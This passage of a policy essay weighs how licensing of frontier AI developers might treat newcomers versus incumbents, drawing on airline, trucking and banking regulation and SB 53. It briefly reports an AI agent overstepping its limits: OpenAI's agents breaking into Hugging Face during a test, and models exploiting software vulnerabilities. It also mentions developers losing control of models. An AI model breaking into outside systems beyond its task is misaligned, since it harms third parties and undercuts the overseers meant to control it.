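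AI is also changing too fast for safety records to stay useful. An airline's accidents in 1990 gave the FAA some evidence about its safety in 1994, when it was flying the same aircraft on the same routes. Singer and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, some risks that had been hypothetical became documented, as models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A lack of incidents in 2024 was therefore no guide to the risks in 2026. The FAA treats a rocket company as partly new again after a big enough change in its vehicle, and by that standard every AI developer becomes partly new with each generation of models. This weakens the case for stricter terms for newer companies, since older companies' records are out of date too.

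If the harm that matters from AI is a single catastrophe, there is no accident rate to start from, whereas there was one for airlines, truckers and banks.

Regulators of older industries also knew what to check. FAA inspectors could compare an airline's maintenance with the manufacturer's programme, and bank examiners could measure capital. The state AI laws mostly require a developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Auditing a company against its own framework has the same weakness, because a vague framework is easier to satisfy than an exacting one. A newcomer therefore has good reason to write a vague one.

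Making a rule stricter does not improve safety if the rule does not work. FMCSA could find out which rules work by trying them on half of its 34,000 new trucking companies. An AI regulator cannot do that with only about nine frontier developers. It would have to rely on conditions whose effect it can test directly, such as requiring a model's safeguards to withstand outside attackers, or on conditions that plainly limit damage, such as isolating a model under test from the internet.

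The comparison also assumes that there are established firms with long records. Established American trucking companies and banks had operated for decades when researchers compared newcomers with them. Among AI developers, only OpenAI has a record of comparable use, and that record is short and includes the break-in at Hugging Face.

The reasoning used in other industries therefore carries over better than the numbers. A regulator of AI developers can still ask how much harm a licence condition would prevent, whom it would affect and when it should end, but it can't use the excess risk of new airlines as an estimate for new AI developers. It has to make assumptions about AI instead, so different assumptions will lead to different licences.

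### If the harm is small and frequent

If most of the harm from AI comes from many limited events, such as leaked data, fraud or an agent that damages a customer's files, the harm grows with activity. A licence condition that costs every company the same is then worth more at a large company. As an invented example, suppose that established developers' agents do an average of $0.10 of harm per hour of work and a newcomer's do three times as much. A condition prevents a quarter of the harm and costs any company $1 million a year.

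| | Established developer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per year | 200 million | 2 million |
| Harm per hour | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Harm prevented per year | $5 million | $150,000 |
| Hours at which the condition pays for itself | 40 million | 13 million |

The condition is worth imposing on the established developer but not on the newcomer, even though the newcomer is three times as dangerous per hour. On this premise, the state laws are right to exempt small firms, but they set the same threshold for newcomers and established companies. A newcomer should come under the condition at about a third of the size at which an established company does. If newcomers' excess risk is only 37%, as in the adjusted airline figures, their threshold should be 29 million hours instead of 40 million, a difference that may not justify a separate rule.

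Conditions that cost little per hour should apply to everyone from the start. One is reporting incidents and hours of use, which would let the regulator replace the invented figures with real ones. A reserve or compulsory insurance would also suit this premise, because a company can pay for harm of this kind afterwards. An insurer would probably charge a newcomer more at first and lower the price as its record grew, which would do some of the regulator's work. The licence could be light, with the extra conditions ending once the newcomer had enough hours to bring its estimated rate down.

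### If the harm is rare and catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer's revenue is a poor guide to whether it could cause such an incident. A start-up could lose control of a powerful model, or let someone steal it, before it had sold anything.

Suppose a condition costs a developer $5 million a year and halves its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do $1 billion of harm, the condition pays for itself when the chance without it is above 1%. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The threshold differs a thousandfold between these cases, and nobody knows the size of the harm to within a factor of ten. How strict a licence should be therefore depends much more on how much damage the model could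 do than on whether a newcomer is two or three times as likely as an incumbent to cause the catastrophe.

On this premise a licence should be strict and depend on capability, and it should set the same standard for every developer, with no exemption for low revenue. Developers should need it before they test a dangerous model internally, not just before release, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The regulator would check newcomers more than incumbents because it knows less about how they are run, and might, for example, have inspectors present for their first large training runs. As with rockets, a newcomer that could not yet show its system was reliable could still go ahead if it limited the harm a failure could do.

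One argument for restricting entry itself is that a new AI developer may add its own risk without reducing anyone else's. A new airline, by contrast, takes many of its passengers from other airlines, so it replaces some of their risk with its own. If nine AI developers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total annual risk would be about 0.9%, and a tenth developer that was just as safe would raise it to about 1.0%. But an incumbent that doubled its own risk, by running twice as many dangerous experiments, would raise the total by the same amount. The argument therefore supports limiting the total amount of dangerous work, but not letting incumbents expand while newcomers wait.

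If the premise turned out to be false, strict terms of this kind would heavily burden every capable newcomer to guard against something that was never likely. A regulator that sets them before there is a record takes this risk.

### If established developers are no safer

The evidence that established AI developers are safer than newcomers is weak. The newcomers had the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, but the grades partly measure openness, and established companies account for most of the known incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years.

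If newcomers and incumbents are equally dangerous when doing the same activity, stricter terms for newcomers prevent no more harm per hour of activity than the same terms would at an incumbent. They would only move customers to companies that are no safer. The strictness of the licence should then depend on how dangerous the activity is, and most inspections should go to the large developers, because they do most of the activity. The regulator also needs a fixed standard, because requiring a newcomer to be as safe as OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be too lenient whenever those companies are careless.

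Such a licence has to cover existing companies too. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board kept almost all newcomers off the main US airline routes. An AI law that licensed today's developers automatically and examined only later applicants could have a similar effect. It would leave the largest risks in place and protect the companies responsible for them from competitors that might be safer.
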